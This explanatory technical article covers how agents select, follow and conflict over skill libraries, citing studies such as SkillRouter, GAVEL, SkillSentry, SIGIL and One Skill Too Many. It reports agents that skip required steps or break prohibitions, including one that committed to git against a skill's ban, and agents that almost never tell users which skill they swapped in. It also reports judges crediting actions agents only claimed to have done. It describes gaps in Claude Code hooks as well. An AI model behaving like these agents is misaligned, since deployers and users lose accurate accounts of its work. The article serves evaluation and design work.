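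A selector that runs only once, at the start of a task, also can't account for needs that arise later. The expense agent might start with a question about a receipt and then discover that the employee paid in a foreign currency. If the currency skill didn't seem relevant at the start, the agent will never see it. As a next step, Liu and colleagues propose repeating the selection during the task.

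### Hierarchical libraries

Sorting the skills into groups also shrinks the choice. The model first picks a group, such as finance or travel, and then picks a skill within it. Li tested this with libraries of up to 120 skills in groups of three. In libraries of 60 or more skills, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from about 45% with a flat list to between 83% and 85% with groups, and GPT-4o's rose from about 63% to 72%.

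The real gain may be smaller. The skills within a group were near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", and Li counted only one of them as correct, so some of the choices scored as errors on the flat list would have worked. The groups were also designed not to overlap, whereas a real procedure for reimbursing travel could belong under either finance or travel. If the model picks the wrong group, it can't choose the right skill in the second step. The method also requires two steps per selection, and Li didn't measure the overhead.

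### Routing on the full text

Descriptions may be good enough for a thousand mostly unrelated skills, but they often fail in very large collections. In *SkillRouter*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about 80,000 public skills for the ones needed in 75 SkillsBench tasks. The strongest existing search system they tried ranked a needed skill first for 68.0% of the tasks when it could read the skills' bodies, but for 24.0% when it had only names and descriptions.

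The likely reason is that a public collection contains many skills for similar jobs, and a short description has too little detail to distinguish them. The median description was 21 words long, and the median body was 704. When Zheng and colleagues had a model read the bodies of the needed skills and rewrite their descriptions, three search systems ranked a needed skill first for 53% to 61% of tasks. The better descriptions recovered much of the loss, but each system still did better with the full text.

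Their own system, SkillRouter, works in three steps:

1. Before any task arrives, a small embedding model converts each skill's name, description and body into numbers.
2. When a task arrives, the system finds the 20 skills with the closest match.
3. A second small model reads the text of those 20 alongside the task and puts them in order.

SkillRouter ranked a needed skill first for 74.0% of the tasks, with a median delay of about half a second. It ran almost six times as fast as the strongest existing system, which is 13 times larger. But its top ten results included, on average, only 70.4% of the skills a task needed. When a task needed several skills, the top ten included all of them only 35.3% of the time.

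Zheng and colleagues also gave SkillRouter's results to four coding agents. The agents solved 14.9% of the tasks with no skills and 32.7% with exactly the right ones. They solved 27.6% with only SkillRouter's top result and 27.8% with its top ten. SkillRouter therefore gave them a little over 70% of the benefit of perfect routing, and the longer list added almost nothing.

### Routing from the model's internal signals

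Search systems rely on a second, usually weaker model to judge what the task needs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Router Within*, instead take the judgment from the agent's own model without showing it a list of skills. Their router, GAVEL, uses the numbers that a language model computes internally for each token as it processes text. It works as follows:

1. When someone installs a skill, the model processes the skill's text once, and the router stores a compressed version of its internal numbers.
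2. During a task, the router compares the numbers for the task's text with those stored for every skill. Each token of the task votes for the skills it matches best.
3. For the leading candidates, about nine on average, the model processes the skill and the task together. The router measures how well the skill's text helps the model predict the task's wording, and how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" when asked whether the skill provides what the task needs.
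4. The router adds the three scores with fixed weights and chooses the skill with the highest total. In a live agent, it loads nothing if the model favours "no" even for the winner.

Only two small mathematical maps, used in the second step, need training. They have 7.9 million parameters in total, and adding a skill requires no further training. GAVEL beat the best alternative by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points on SkillRouter's benchmark and by 13.4 points on a collection of mostly web-based procedures.

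The largest effect was in a live test on Skill-Use, where Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, opened the right skill on 1.1% of tasks when it had to pick from a list and on 90.9% with GAVEL. GAVEL loaded nothing on about 5% of tasks and the wrong skill on roughly 4%. Two search systems reached 80.0% and 89.7%, but they loaded a skill on every task, whether or not it needed one. Chen and colleagues point out that GAVEL beat several much larger models running in Codex. Their comparison leaves out GPT-5.5, which Han and colleagues measured at 96.6% in Codex with an ordinary list. A strong model with a modest library of skills may not need a router like GAVEL.

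GAVEL can also select a skill in the middle of a task. Chen and colleagues built 372 simulated sessions in which the need for a skill arises partway through, for example from a tool's result or after the agent has read the wrong skill. GAVEL led the next best system by 8.6 to 21.9 points across four kinds of session. The sessions mark when the skill becomes necessary, so the scores measure how well GAVEL chooses a skill once prompted. In the live agent, a separately trained trigger has to detect that moment.

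GAVEL requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a deployer can use it with a downloadable model but generally not with a proprietary model accessed through its provider's interface. The deployer also has to process every skill once and run about nine additional passes of the model for each choice. Like SkillRouter's top result, GAVEL's choice is a single skill, so a task that needs three skills requires three correct choices.

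### What a recorded choice gives an auditor

Suppose the expense agent files a claim without validating it, and the trace shows no skill load. An auditor can't tell whether the model considered the expense skill and rejected it or never considered it. With a separate selector, the harness can save the task text the selector received, the skills it could choose from and the names it returned. An empty list from the selector records a decision that no skill applied. If the selector returned the expense skill and the agent never opened it, the auditor knows the fault came after selection.

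In Liu and colleagues' tests with 1,000 irrelevant skills, the combined selector picked 81.9% of the needed skills, and the agents opened 67.1%. The selector therefore missed about 18% of the needed skills, and the agents failed to open another 15% that it had selected. The difference is useful because the two losses need different fixes. A deployer might fix the first with a better description or a longer shortlist. Neither would do much for the second, but the harness could insert the selected skill's full text instead of waiting for the agent to request it.

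A separate selector is also easier to test in advance. With the largest list, Liu and colleagues' agents took about 17 minutes and nearly two million tokens per run, whereas selection by a model took a median of 19 seconds and about 37,000 tokens. A deployer could run a year's past requests through the selector before and after adding a skill, and see which requests get different skills. This would catch cases where a new skill disrupts an old one whose files haven't changed. The test would only measure which skills the agent is shown, so the agent's decision to open them would still need testing in full runs.

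How much an auditor can learn from the record depends on the kind of selector. The model-based selector in Liu and colleagues' experiment returned only skill names, because it was instructed not to explain its choices so that the output would be easy to process. A search system can save a score for every skill, so an auditor might find that the expense skill ranked 21st when the system forwarded only the top 20. GAVEL could also save its three scores for each candidate. To reproduce any of these choices, the deployer has to save the selector's version and settings, the skill library as it stood at the time, and the names the selector returned.

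## Whether the agent follows a skill it has loaded

An agent that has loaded the right skill can still skip a step, do it too late or do something the skill forbids. Adherence is the share of a loaded skill's applicable instructions that the agent follows. In *SkillSentry*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe two failures with a skill for analysing economic data. The skill tells the agent to convert figures with different frequencies, such as monthly and quarterly ones, to a common frequency before comparing them. Claude Code answered one request correctly with this skill, but in some later runs of the same request it skipped the conversion and got the answer wrong. The skill also prescribes a filter setting of 1,600 for quarterly data. After the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, Codex used 100, the setting for annual data.

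### Scoring a run against a skill

Researchers measure adherence by splitting a skill into separate requirements, then using the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's steps, to mark each one as followed, skipped or contradicted. Suppose an employee asks the expense agent to file Tuesday's $50 taxi fare, which includes a 25% tip. The agent opens the skill, asks why the employee took the taxi, files the claim and then runs validate.py, which reports that the claim passes.

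| Requirement | What the trace shows | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the amount, date and purpose | The request gave the first two, and the agent asked for the third | Followed |
| Read the policy FAQ if the answer is not obvious | The agent never opened it, although the large tip raised a policy question | Skipped |
| Run validate.py before filing | The agent ran it after filing | Contradicted |
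| Never file a claim that fails the check | The claim passed | Followed |

The agent followed two of the four requirements, so its adherence is 50%. The employee wouldn't notice anything wrong, because the claim happened to be valid.

The score also depends on how the researcher divides the text into requirements. If "run validate.py" and "do so before filing" are separate requirements, the agent followed three out of five, or 60%. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which an agent that breaks a required order fails every requirement attached to that order. If "run validate.py" and "file the claim" are separate requirements with their order attached to both, the agent fails both and scores 40%. A deployer can use such a score to compare two versions of an agent only if the list of requirements stays the same.

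Adherence scores also depend on which requirements are counted. Han and colleagues' Skill-Use benchmark, which measures adherence as well as loading, excludes any requirement that a strong model would meet without having seen the skill. A requirement to ask for the date of an expense would probably be excluded, since most competent models would ask anyway. The scores therefore cover only what a model wouldn't do by default, though a "followed" mark still doesn't prove that the skill caused the action.

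### Using a model as the judge

A program can check whether the agent called validate.py before the filing. Deciding whether a policy question was "not obvious" takes judgment, and researchers usually have another language model do it.

While building Skill-Use, Han and colleagues found that such judges gave agents credit for actions the agents had described but never carried out, so they had the judge rely on tool calls and files instead of the agent's own account. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) don't tell the judge whether the agent's answer was correct, so a correct answer can't be counted as evidence that the agent followed the skill.

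Judges are also inconsistent. Han and colleagues had the same model score 83 runs three times. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the three rounds scored 0.60 for required steps and 0.47 for prohibitions, although only 39 of the runs had scores for prohibitions. The judge was most consistent on clear successes and clear failures. Human annotators also disagreed at times, giving the same mark on 86 of 100 items.

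This noise in the judge's marks has little effect on averages over a hundred or more tasks, and the ranking of the models barely changed between rounds. It is a bigger problem for an auditor examining a single disputed claim, because the judge might mark the same trace differently the next day. A deployer should word the most important requirements so that a program can check whether the agent met them, as in "run validate.py before filing".

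### How much of a skill agents follow

In *OpenSkillEval*, Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026) examined traces from agents that made presentations, websites, posters, charts and reports. They placed a relevant skill in the folder where each agent product looks for skills, then sampled 100 tasks per agent. On average, the agents read the skill in about 48% of runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 read it in only about 20%. The agents that read it took an average of 4.4 steps before opening it.

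When the researchers explicitly told agents to use the skill, the average rose to 94% and the first reading moved up to step 3.3. But agents that had read the skill still skipped some of its steps and contradicted others. Ying and colleagues show the shares of skipped and contradicted steps only in a chart, based on judgments by Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. They describe a human check of the scores for finished work, but not of the marks for individual steps.

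Even with the explicit instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 read the skill in fewer than half of its chart and report tasks, compared with over 95% of its presentation tasks. Ying and colleagues interpret this as the model being sensibly selective, and their other results partly support this. Skills for charts and reports improved the overall score by less than 0.04 on a five-point scale, so skipping them made little difference to the quality of the work. But if a company wrote its procedure to meet a legal duty, an agent that chooses whether to read it is a problem even when the report looks good.

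Han and colleagues measured how agents behave after loading a skill. They score required steps ("compliance") separately from prohibitions ("boundary"), and weight some requirements more heavily than others. The table covers only runs in which the agent loaded the skill.

| Model | Steps followed, Claude Code | Prohibitions respected, Claude Code | Steps followed, Codex | Prohibitions respected, Codex |
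|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.6% | 70.9% | 62.6% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.8% | 71.0% | 62.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5% | 72.3% | 49.0% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.8% | 69.9% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.8% | 63.2% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 59.2% | 69.8% | 49.7% | 65.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 57.6% | 46.4% | 52.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 59.0% | 65.0% | 30.4% | 57.1% |

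Every model carried out fewer than two thirds of the required steps. GPT-5.5 loaded the right skill almost every time in both products, but followed far fewer of the skill's steps in Codex than in the other. A deployer who counted only skill loads would have missed this difference.

Agents usually respected prohibitions more reliably than they completed required steps. The exceptions in the table are GLM-5.1 (narrowly) and Kimi-K2.6, both in Claude Code. The general pattern probably arises because an agent can respect a prohibition by doing nothing but must act at the right moment to complete a required step. The benchmark's averages for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code support this explanation. They imply that it respected about 64% of prohibitions in runs where it never opened the skill, compared with 70% where it did, and completed about 37% and 59% of required steps, respectively. The two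 groups of runs cover different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a high score on prohibitions seems to depend little on the skill.

Security skills reversed the pattern. Agents carried out a reasonable share of the safety steps but obeyed fewer prohibitions than in any other category. This matters because a forbidden action in a security procedure is likely to do more damage than one in a formatting guide.

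Agents followed skills for files, databases and data science most closely. These skills tend to name a specific tool, format or operation. Agents followed skills for business analysis and software architecture less closely, and those skills leave much of the planning to the agent.

### When partial adherence is worse than none

Han and colleagues combined the two measures into one score for runs that loaded the skill:

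$$\text{score} = 0.7 \times \text{steps followed} + 0.3 \times \text{prohibitions respected}$$

The taxi run followed one of three steps and respected the only prohibition, so it would score about 0.53 if its requirements were weighted equally. The researchers then compared each of 779 Claude Code runs that had loaded the skill with a run of the same model on the same task without any skills. Runs that scored below roughly 0.5 completed less of the task than the runs without skills, and those above that level completed more. Han and colleagues suggest that an agent that follows half a procedure commits itself to the skill's tools or format without finishing the job. Part of the pattern could have a simpler cause, because a run that goes wrong for any reason tends to score lower on both following the skill and completing the task.

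Cho and Park also found that loading a skill can make a model's answers worse. They tested 17 models on the same coding problems with and without a small library of skills. In one sample of 80 problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did 15.6 percentage points worse on the problems where it retrieved skills than it had on those same problems without the library. It still did 6.2 points better on those problems than on the ones where it retrieved no skills, because it had retrieved skills mostly for problems that were easier for it.

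### Preloading the skill

A deployer can avoid missed loads by putting the skill's full text into the initial instructions. Han and colleagues tested this in Codex by running each task once with the skill preloaded and once with the agent left to open it. Preloading made agents more likely to use the skill, especially when the model often failed to open skills itself or the skill had an uninformative name, such as moltbook-validator. When an agent used the skill in both runs, its scores were nearly the same.

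Preloading therefore improves routing but does little for adherence. In the earlier expense example, preloading would raise the share of claims the agent handles with the skill in context from 90% to 100%. The agent would still validate only 95% of those claims, and the Skill-Use results suggest that 95% is optimistic for a rule the model wouldn't follow by default.

### Procedures that agents adapt or add to

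A step marked "skipped" may be one the agent sensibly left out, and a list of requirements doesn't capture steps the agent adds. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined both skipped and added steps in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. They ran 87 SkillsBench tasks with and without skills on nine combinations of model and harness, three times each. In the runs with skills, the prompt included an instruction to consult and use them.

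Skills raised the average pass rate in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 percentage points. But on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Traces and finished files showed that agents followed some procedures, skipped or adapted others, and added operations that the skill lacked. Cheng and colleagues give examples of these behaviours but don't count them, so the study doesn't show how often they occur.

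One task asked agents to clean up laboratory results recorded in mixed units. A skill called medical-unit-converter matched the topic, but it worked only when the agent already knew the original unit. The agent had to identify the units and remove incomplete records without instructions. An agent could follow every line of such a skill and still make its most consequential decisions without guidance, and a deployer who read only the adherence score would not know this.

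More explicit instructions can help an agent follow the skills it has loaded. For tasks with three or more skills, Cheng and colleagues added instructions that named the intermediate files each step should produce and the later steps that needed them. Pass rates were 6.5 to 11.4 points higher than with a general request to use the skills. On a task that required copying figures from photographed receipts into a spreadsheet, GPT-5.5 in Codex failed all three runs with the general request and passed all three with the detailed instructions. In one of the successful runs, it used the saved text from the receipts to find and correct errors. Reviewers can also inspect intermediate files like these along with the final answer.

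### Instructions and enforced steps

A skill's text can only influence the model, however clearly it is written. The instruction "Before filing a claim, run scripts/validate.py on it" makes the model more likely to run the script first, but an ordinary harness doesn't check whether it did. If the model calls the filing tool first, the harness files the unvalidated claim.

A hook can prevent this. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, Claude Code can pass the name and arguments of each tool call to a script before running it. If the script returns a particular code, Claude Code cancels the call and sends the script's explanation to the model. The expense agent's deployer could write a hook that blocks the filing tool unless validate.py has passed the exact claim being filed. The block would apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts.

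Hooks have gaps of their own, and several of them are easy to overlook:

- If the hook's script crashes, Claude Code usually lets the action go ahead, unless the deployer has configured failures to block it.
- A hook that watches only the file-editing tools misses files that the agent changes through a shell command.
- A hook can keep the agent from finishing until the work is complete, but by default Claude Code overrides it after eight blocks in a row with no tool call in between.
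- Some hooks ask a language model to make the decision, which brings back the uncertainty that the deployer wanted to remove.
- A hook in a skill's own metadata becomes active only once someone has invoked the skill.

The last gap matters most for the expense agent, because a validation hook stored in the skill won't run if the agent files a claim without loading that skill. The deployer should put the hook in the agent's general settings instead.

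A script offers a more limited guarantee. In *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them*, a paper on his own company's product, Peilivanidis (2026) writes that the model decides when to run the code, and the code determines how the action happens. For example, validate.py applies the same spending limit every time the agent runs it, but the agent may never run it, or may give it the wrong amount.

Lu and colleagues use hooks to keep an agent close to a written procedure while the model still chooses each action. Their system, SkillSentry, works as follows:

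1. A language model converts the skill into a list of steps, with their order, any fixed settings and the steps that the agent must complete.
2. The model studies past successes and failures to learn which commands count as carrying out each step, and which commands tend to precede a failure.
3. During a run, hooks compare the agent's commands with the list. When the agent reaches a step, it receives advice for that step only.
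4. If the agent departs from the procedure, the system asks it to plan again. It also checks that the agent has completed the required steps before it accepts the final answer.

Across 15 skills, SkillSentry raised the average success rate by 24.1% and reduced the spread of success rates between repeated runs by 41.1%. Timing contributed to this, as advice given at the relevant step produced a 5.8% higher success rate and 26.8% less spread than the same advice in the system prompt. These figures measure success, so they don't directly show how many more steps the agents followed, but the smaller spread should make the agents easier to predict.

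### Turning a skill into a program

Dantanarayana and colleagues go further and translate the skill into a program that controls the order of the steps. One test case for their compiler, SIGIL, is a public skill for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The skill instructs the agent to check whether data contains protected health information and, if it does, to confirm that a contract called a business associate agreement is in place before the data goes to an outside company.

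1. A language model extracts the requirements from the skill. It records the passage each one comes from, whether the skill requires, permits or forbids the action, and under what conditions. The model then compares the list with the skill to look for omissions.
2. It sorts the operations by who should carry them out. Software can look up the agreement if a registry is available. The model has to judge whether a text contains health information. When a summary might affect a clinical decision, the program passes it to a reviewing agent, which chooses its own steps.
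3. The model arranges the operations in a graph. If the data contains health information, the path leads to the lookup. A valid agreement leads to transmission, and any other result ends in a block.
4. SIGIL checks the graph for missing requirements, broken links and steps that lack their inputs. It sends problems back for repair and stops if it can't resolve them.
5. Fixed rules turn the finished graph into a program, without any further use of a model.

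The finished program has no path that sends data marked as health information to an outside company without a valid agreement. Compilation fixes the order of the steps, so the model can no longer skip the lookup. But the model's classification still determines which path the program takes, and if the model misclassifies a patient's record as containing no health information, the program never reaches the lookup.

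The researchers compiled 11 skills for legal compliance, scientific validation and clinical work into programs, and tested them on 33 tasks with three runs each. Agents that worked from the original SKILL.md files averaged 26.2% to 54.0% adherence, depending on the model. All four models scored 100% with programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, and 96.4% to 100% with programs compiled by two other models.

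Rewording the skills helped far less than compiling them into programs. An automatic method that rewrote the skills over 45 trials to improve adherence raised GPT-4o's score only from 32.6% to 37.2%. The compiled programs also used 21% to 45% fewer tokens for three of the four models, not counting the tokens used for compilation. The small model Llama-3.1-8B used more than twice as many tokens with the compiled programs, because it had previously stopped before finishing the procedure. On SkillsBench, the average share of checks passed rose by 3.5 to 35.7 percentage points.

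The perfect scores are somewhat suspect. Claude Opus 5 built only 83.7% of the requirements into the program's structure, and that figure includes steps where the program forces a call to the model but can't guarantee a correct answer. The other 16.3% remained as text that the model might not follow. The tasks must have been forgiving or the judge lenient for Llama-3.1-8B to satisfy every requirement in every run. The judge, GPT-5, saw the program's code as well as the trace, which may have made it more lenient, although its rules gave no automatic credit for structure. Even so, the gap between 26% and 100% is so large that lenient judging probably doesn't explain all of it.

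Compilation can also lose instructions. GPT-5.6-Sol left out 2.5% of the requirements altogether, and passing SIGIL's checks doesn't prove that a program matches its skill. The deployer therefore has to review the program as well as the skill, and also has to recompile the skill whenever its text changes.

### What fixed steps cost

Forcing an agent to follow a procedure also stops it from abandoning a bad one. Cheng and colleagues describe an exam-scheduling task that allowed several methods, but the skills favoured integer programming, an exact mathematical technique. Without skills, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved the task in all three runs, at least once by a simpler search. With the skills, it ran out of time in all three. GPT-5.5 passed every run with the same skills. In one run its solver process was cut short, so it switched to an approximate method that the task allowed, kept a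 workable timetable and checked the files before delivering them. A program that required integer programming would have prevented that switch.

Ying and colleagues found a similar drawback in a slide-making skill that set hard limits on how much each slide could hold. Agents that used it tended to leave out required content when the source material was dense, and their presentations scored slightly lower overall than those made without a skill.

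The best reply is to require a particular result and let the agent choose the method wherever the method doesn't matter. Cheng and colleagues recommend that a skill state which results and constraints any alternative method must preserve, and that an agent relax a justified check only with evidence that the check is wrong. They based this advice on comparing cases and haven't tested it in a controlled experiment, but it fits the exam example well. The deployer could enforce a final check that no student has two exams at once and let the agent choose how to build the timetable. SIGIL similarly hands open-ended parts of a skill to an agent instead of inventing steps for them.

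For the expense agent, running validate.py before filing is a good candidate for enforcement, because the agent has no legitimate reason to file first. Instructions on how to ask about the purpose of a taxi ride can stay as text. Cases that the skill's author didn't foresee are more difficult. If validate.py rejects every receipt in a foreign currency, a strict hook will block valid claims, so the deployer also needs a way for the agent to pass a blocked claim to a person.

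## What happens when two skills conflict

A library can contain two skills for the same job. Suppose the travel department adds a skill named travel-claims to a library that already has expense-report, from the finance department. Both explain how to file a taxi fare, but only expense-report tells the agent to run validate.py first. An agent that opens travel-claims hasn't clearly chosen the wrong skill, since the fare is a travel cost, but it files the claim without the finance department's check.

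Two skills conflict when what a user gets from one changes because the other is also available. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, distinguish two forms. In substitution, the agent uses the other skill instead. For example, it might file the fare as travel-claims describes and never run validate.py. In interference, the agent uses the first skill but the result still changes. It might load both skills and run validate.py, but skip asking the purpose of the ride because travel-claims doesn't require it. Detecting either form requires comparing the agent's behaviour when both skills are installed with its behaviour when only the first is.

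### Which rules can be followed together

Two skills can contradict each other on one point and be compatible on everything else. *One Skill Takes Over* (Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad, 2026) sorts the rules of such a pair into four kinds. One of its examples is a pair of skills for writing commit messages, the notes programmers attach to each saved change in their code.

| Kind of rule | Skill "conventional-commits" | Skill "ticket-first-commits" | Can a message satisfy both? |
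|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Start the first line with a type of change, such as "feat:" or "fix:" | Start the first line with the ticket number, such as PAY-311 | No |
| Shared | Include a line on whether the author tested the change | Include the same line | Yes, with one line |
| Entangled | Put the author's sign-off on the last line | End with a reference to the ticket | Yes, if the sign-off comes right after the reference |
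| Exclusive | Add lines for the reason, the risk and any breaking change | Write the body as a list, and add lines for the component and how to undo the change | Yes |

Each skill has six rules. One message can satisfy all six rules from the skill that has priority, plus the other skill's entangled rule and its three exclusive rules, for a total of ten distinct rules. The message has to break only the other skill's rule about the first line.

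People can miss entangled rules when they compare two skills. One of the three researchers, who hadn't seen the intended labels, read 16 pairs of skills, each containing one entangled pair of rules. This researcher found every contradictory pair of rules and every shared pair, but labelled 8 of the 16 entangled pairs correctly, mistook 4 for contradictions and overlooked 4.

### Skills with the same name

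If two skills have the same name, the harness may choose one before either reaches the model, and the rules for choosing differ between products. The table covers the case where a team keeps a skill in a project's folder and one member has a personal skill with the same name. Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI are command-line coding agents from Google and GitHub.

| Product | What happens |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | The personal skill replaces the project skill |
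| Codex | Both skills can appear in the list |
| Gemini CLI | The project skill replaces the personal skill |
| Copilot CLI | The project skill replaces the personal skill |

The rule for Codex comes from OpenAI's documentation, and the rule for Gemini CLI comes from Google's *Managing Agent Skills*. Yan and colleagues report the rule for Copilot CLI. The implementation guide on the Agent Skills website calls the project-first rule "the universal convention", but neither Claude Code nor Codex follows it. The guide also advises developers to log a warning whenever one skill hides another.

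A deployer who uses two of these products should expect the same files to produce different behaviour. Suppose the finance team keeps expense-report in a shared project, and an employee has an old copy in a personal folder. Claude Code uses the old copy, and Gemini CLI uses the team's version. In Codex, the model may see two entries called expense-report and have to choose. Passing a test in one product is therefore weak evidence of which file the agent will use in another.

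An unusual name prevents the harness from replacing the team's skill, but the model then has both skills available and chooses between them. A company that needs everyone to use its version can instead have an administrator install it for the whole organisation in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, skills installed this way take priority over personal skills, which take priority over project skills.

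A plugin is a weaker way to distribute such a skill, because Claude Code adds the plugin's name as a prefix to the plugin's skill and lists it alongside a project skill of the same name. Yan and colleagues tested 81 of these same-name pairs, and the models used the project skill in 58.0% of runs and the plugin skill in 2.9%.

Replacing a skill in the list doesn't fully remove it either. The researchers also ran the 81 pairs with the second skill in the personal folder, so it replaced the project skill. The project skill appeared in none of the 243 lists, but the models still opened its files in 29.2% of runs because they were still in the project folder. Claude Opus 5 did so in 53.1% of its runs.

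### How common overlapping skills are

Users often end up with overlapping skills without choosing the pair, because teams, individual employees and plugins all add their own. Yan and colleagues looked for such pairs in public code repositories and prepared them for testing as follows:

1. They collected the files of 20,947 repositories and worked out which skills Claude Code would load in each project.
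2. They paired each skill with others that had similar names and descriptions, some from the same project and some by other authors. This produced 822,109 candidate pairs.
3. The model GPT-6 Astra read a random sample of 3,754 pairs and judged that the two skills did the same job in 1,639 of them.
4. The researchers selected 312 of these pairs for which they could run the first skill offline and check its requirements.
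5. For each pair, GPT-6 Astra wrote a request and a small set of starting files. The request described the job without mentioning a skill or its conventions.

An estimated 23.5% of installed skills share a project with another skill that does the same job. In projects that had copied a whole collection of skills, the share was 37%, compared with 19% elsewhere. Copying doesn't explain every case, because in 31% of the confirmed pairs from a single project, neither skill existed anywhere else.

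The true share is probably higher, because the researchers checked only the most similar skill in each project, and public repositories rarely show the personal skills and plugins that people add. For 63.7% of installed skills, the closest match by another author did the same job, so users have many chances to add an overlapping skill.

Software can't reliably find these pairs by comparing descriptions alone, so a person or a model has to read the skills' bodies. When two descriptions by different authors were not nearly identical, GPT-6 Astra confirmed only 10% to 37% of the pairs at each level of similarity.

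### What the agent stops doing

Yan and colleagues ran each of the 312 pairs in Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. They compared runs with only the first skill, which they call the installed skill, with runs that also had the similar skill. They also ran the installed skill with an unrelated one, to separate the effect of similarity from that of a longer list.

| Skills available | Runs that used the installed skill | Runs that used only the other skill | Runs that used neither |
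|---|---|---|---|
| Installed skill alone | 70% | | 30% |
| Installed and unrelated skill | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| Installed and similar skill | 50% | 12% | 38% |

Adding a similar skill reduced use of the installed skill by 19.9 percentage points. Adding an unrelated skill reduced it by 5.9 points, so even one unrelated addition caused some missed loads. Most of the extra loss with the similar skill came from agents using it instead of the installed one, since the share of runs that used neither skill was almost the same in both cases.

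A deployer who checked only whether the agent finished the task would have seen no problem. Task completion was 1.9 points higher with the similar skill, a difference that could be due to chance. Completion would not be expected to fall, because two skills compete precisely when they can do the same job.

The loss appeared in the requirements specific to the installed skill. Before any run, GPT-6 Astra extracted requirements that a competent model wouldn't normally meet without the skill, and marked as exclusive those that the similar skill lacked. The share of exclusive requirements that agents met fell by 5.6 percentage points when the similar skill was present. Agents met just as many of the requirements that both skills contained.

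That average understates the effect on the runs that changed, because it also includes runs in which the agent used the installed skill as before. When agents opened the similar skill first, they failed 37% of the exclusive requirements that they had met with the installed skill alone. They also failed 8% of the shared ones, which roughly indicates how many would have failed on a second attempt anyway.

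One of the lost requirements was a ban on any change to git, the system that records versions of the code. It came from a project's checkpoint skill, which tells the agent to save a note about unfinished work so that someone can resume it later. With only this skill installed, Haiku 4.5 wrote the note and left git alone. The researchers then added a similar skill named checkpoint-2. Given the same request, Haiku used checkpoint-2 and committed the work, recording a new version in git. It didn't mention which skill it had used, and both runs counted as completed.

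Here, a second skill led the agent to do what the first one forbids, even though an agent can often obey a prohibition by doing nothing.

The agent is unlikely to tell users about a substitution. In the 113 runs where the similar skill replaced the installed one, the final reply named the skill only once (0.9%). It never mentioned that another suitable skill was available or asked the user to choose. Across all runs with both skills available, Opus 5 disclosed its choice more often, but it still named the skill it had used in only 21.0% of them.

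The researchers could identify substitutions because they had the full record of tool calls, including every skill file the agent opened. Gemini CLI gives users more warning because, according to Google, the agent must ask permission each time it activates a skill. The user can notice an unexpected name in the request, but won't necessarily learn that the agent passed over another skill.

### How far these results carry over

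The effect also appeared in Codex, where Yan and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three OpenAI models and 193 of their confirmed pairs. The similar skill lowered use of the installed skill by 18.2 points, compared with 20.1 points for the same pairs in Claude Code.

With both skills available, models differed widely in whether they used them. Opus 5 used both in 36.8% of runs and neither in 15.5%, while Haiku 4.5 used neither in 56.4%. The order of the two skills in the list had almost no effect on which one the models used.

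Scripts checked some of the requirements, and GPT-6 Astra judged the rest. The loss was larger on the requirements that scripts checked (4.2 points) than on those the model judged (1.2 points), so bias in the model's judgments is unlikely to have caused it.

The researchers raised Claude Code's default limit on the skill list so that the models could read both skills' descriptions. The default would have removed at least one of the two descriptions from 95.8% of the lists that Opus 5 received. In ordinary use, a model may therefore have to choose between a described skill and a bare name, or between two bare names. The experiment doesn't show whether that makes substitution more or less common.

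### When both skills are in the context

Most of the loss in Claude Code came from runs that never used the installed skill. Better routing might prevent those losses, but it wouldn't help if the agent loaded both skills and then followed only one. Razmara and colleagues tested that case by putting the full text of two skills into the system prompt, along with an instruction to follow every rule that applied.

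The SkillClash benchmark has 16 pairs of invented skills for jobs such as commit messages, bug reports and database queries. Each skill has six rules and a worked example. A program checks every rule, and each pair comes with a sample answer that satisfies all ten achievable rules. The researchers tested five small open-weight models and two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1.

With one skill in the context, the models followed 93% to 99% of its rules. Adding a second skill for the same job lowered that share to 61–62% for every model. An unrelated second skill had no effect, so the longer context wasn't the cause. Contradictions between the skills weren't the main cause either, because the share fell by 28 to 35 points even among rules the model could always have followed.

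The models usually followed one skill and ignored the other. In 45% to 78% of outputs, depending on the model, they followed all three exclusive rules of one skill and none of the other's. Razmara and colleagues call this pattern takeover. In the commit-message example, the small model Qwen3-4B followed all six rules of ticket-first-commits but left out the reason, risk, breaking change and sign-off that conventional-commits requires, although there was room for all four.

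#### Why one skill takes over

When two skills conflict, one can take over the output, and the worked examples in the skills cause most of this takeover. Each example shows a complete output in its skill's format, and the models tended to copy one format whole. Removing the examples from both skills reduced takeover from 45–78% of outputs to 7–41% across the six models tested.

When the researchers kept only one skill's example, that skill prevailed in 67% to 93% of takeovers on five of six models. Moving the example to the other skill reversed the result. The sixth model, Phi-4-mini, nearly always followed whichever skill came second.

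The researchers then ended both files with the same example, which followed both skills' rules. Takeover fell to between 1% and 15%, although the skills were still in separate files. This is strong evidence that the content of the examples matters more than the number of files.

Examples don't account for all of the failures. Even when two skills were fully compatible, with no examples and no contradictory or entangled rules, four of six models followed all the exclusive rules of both skills 24 to 33 percentage points less often than their single-skill results would predict.

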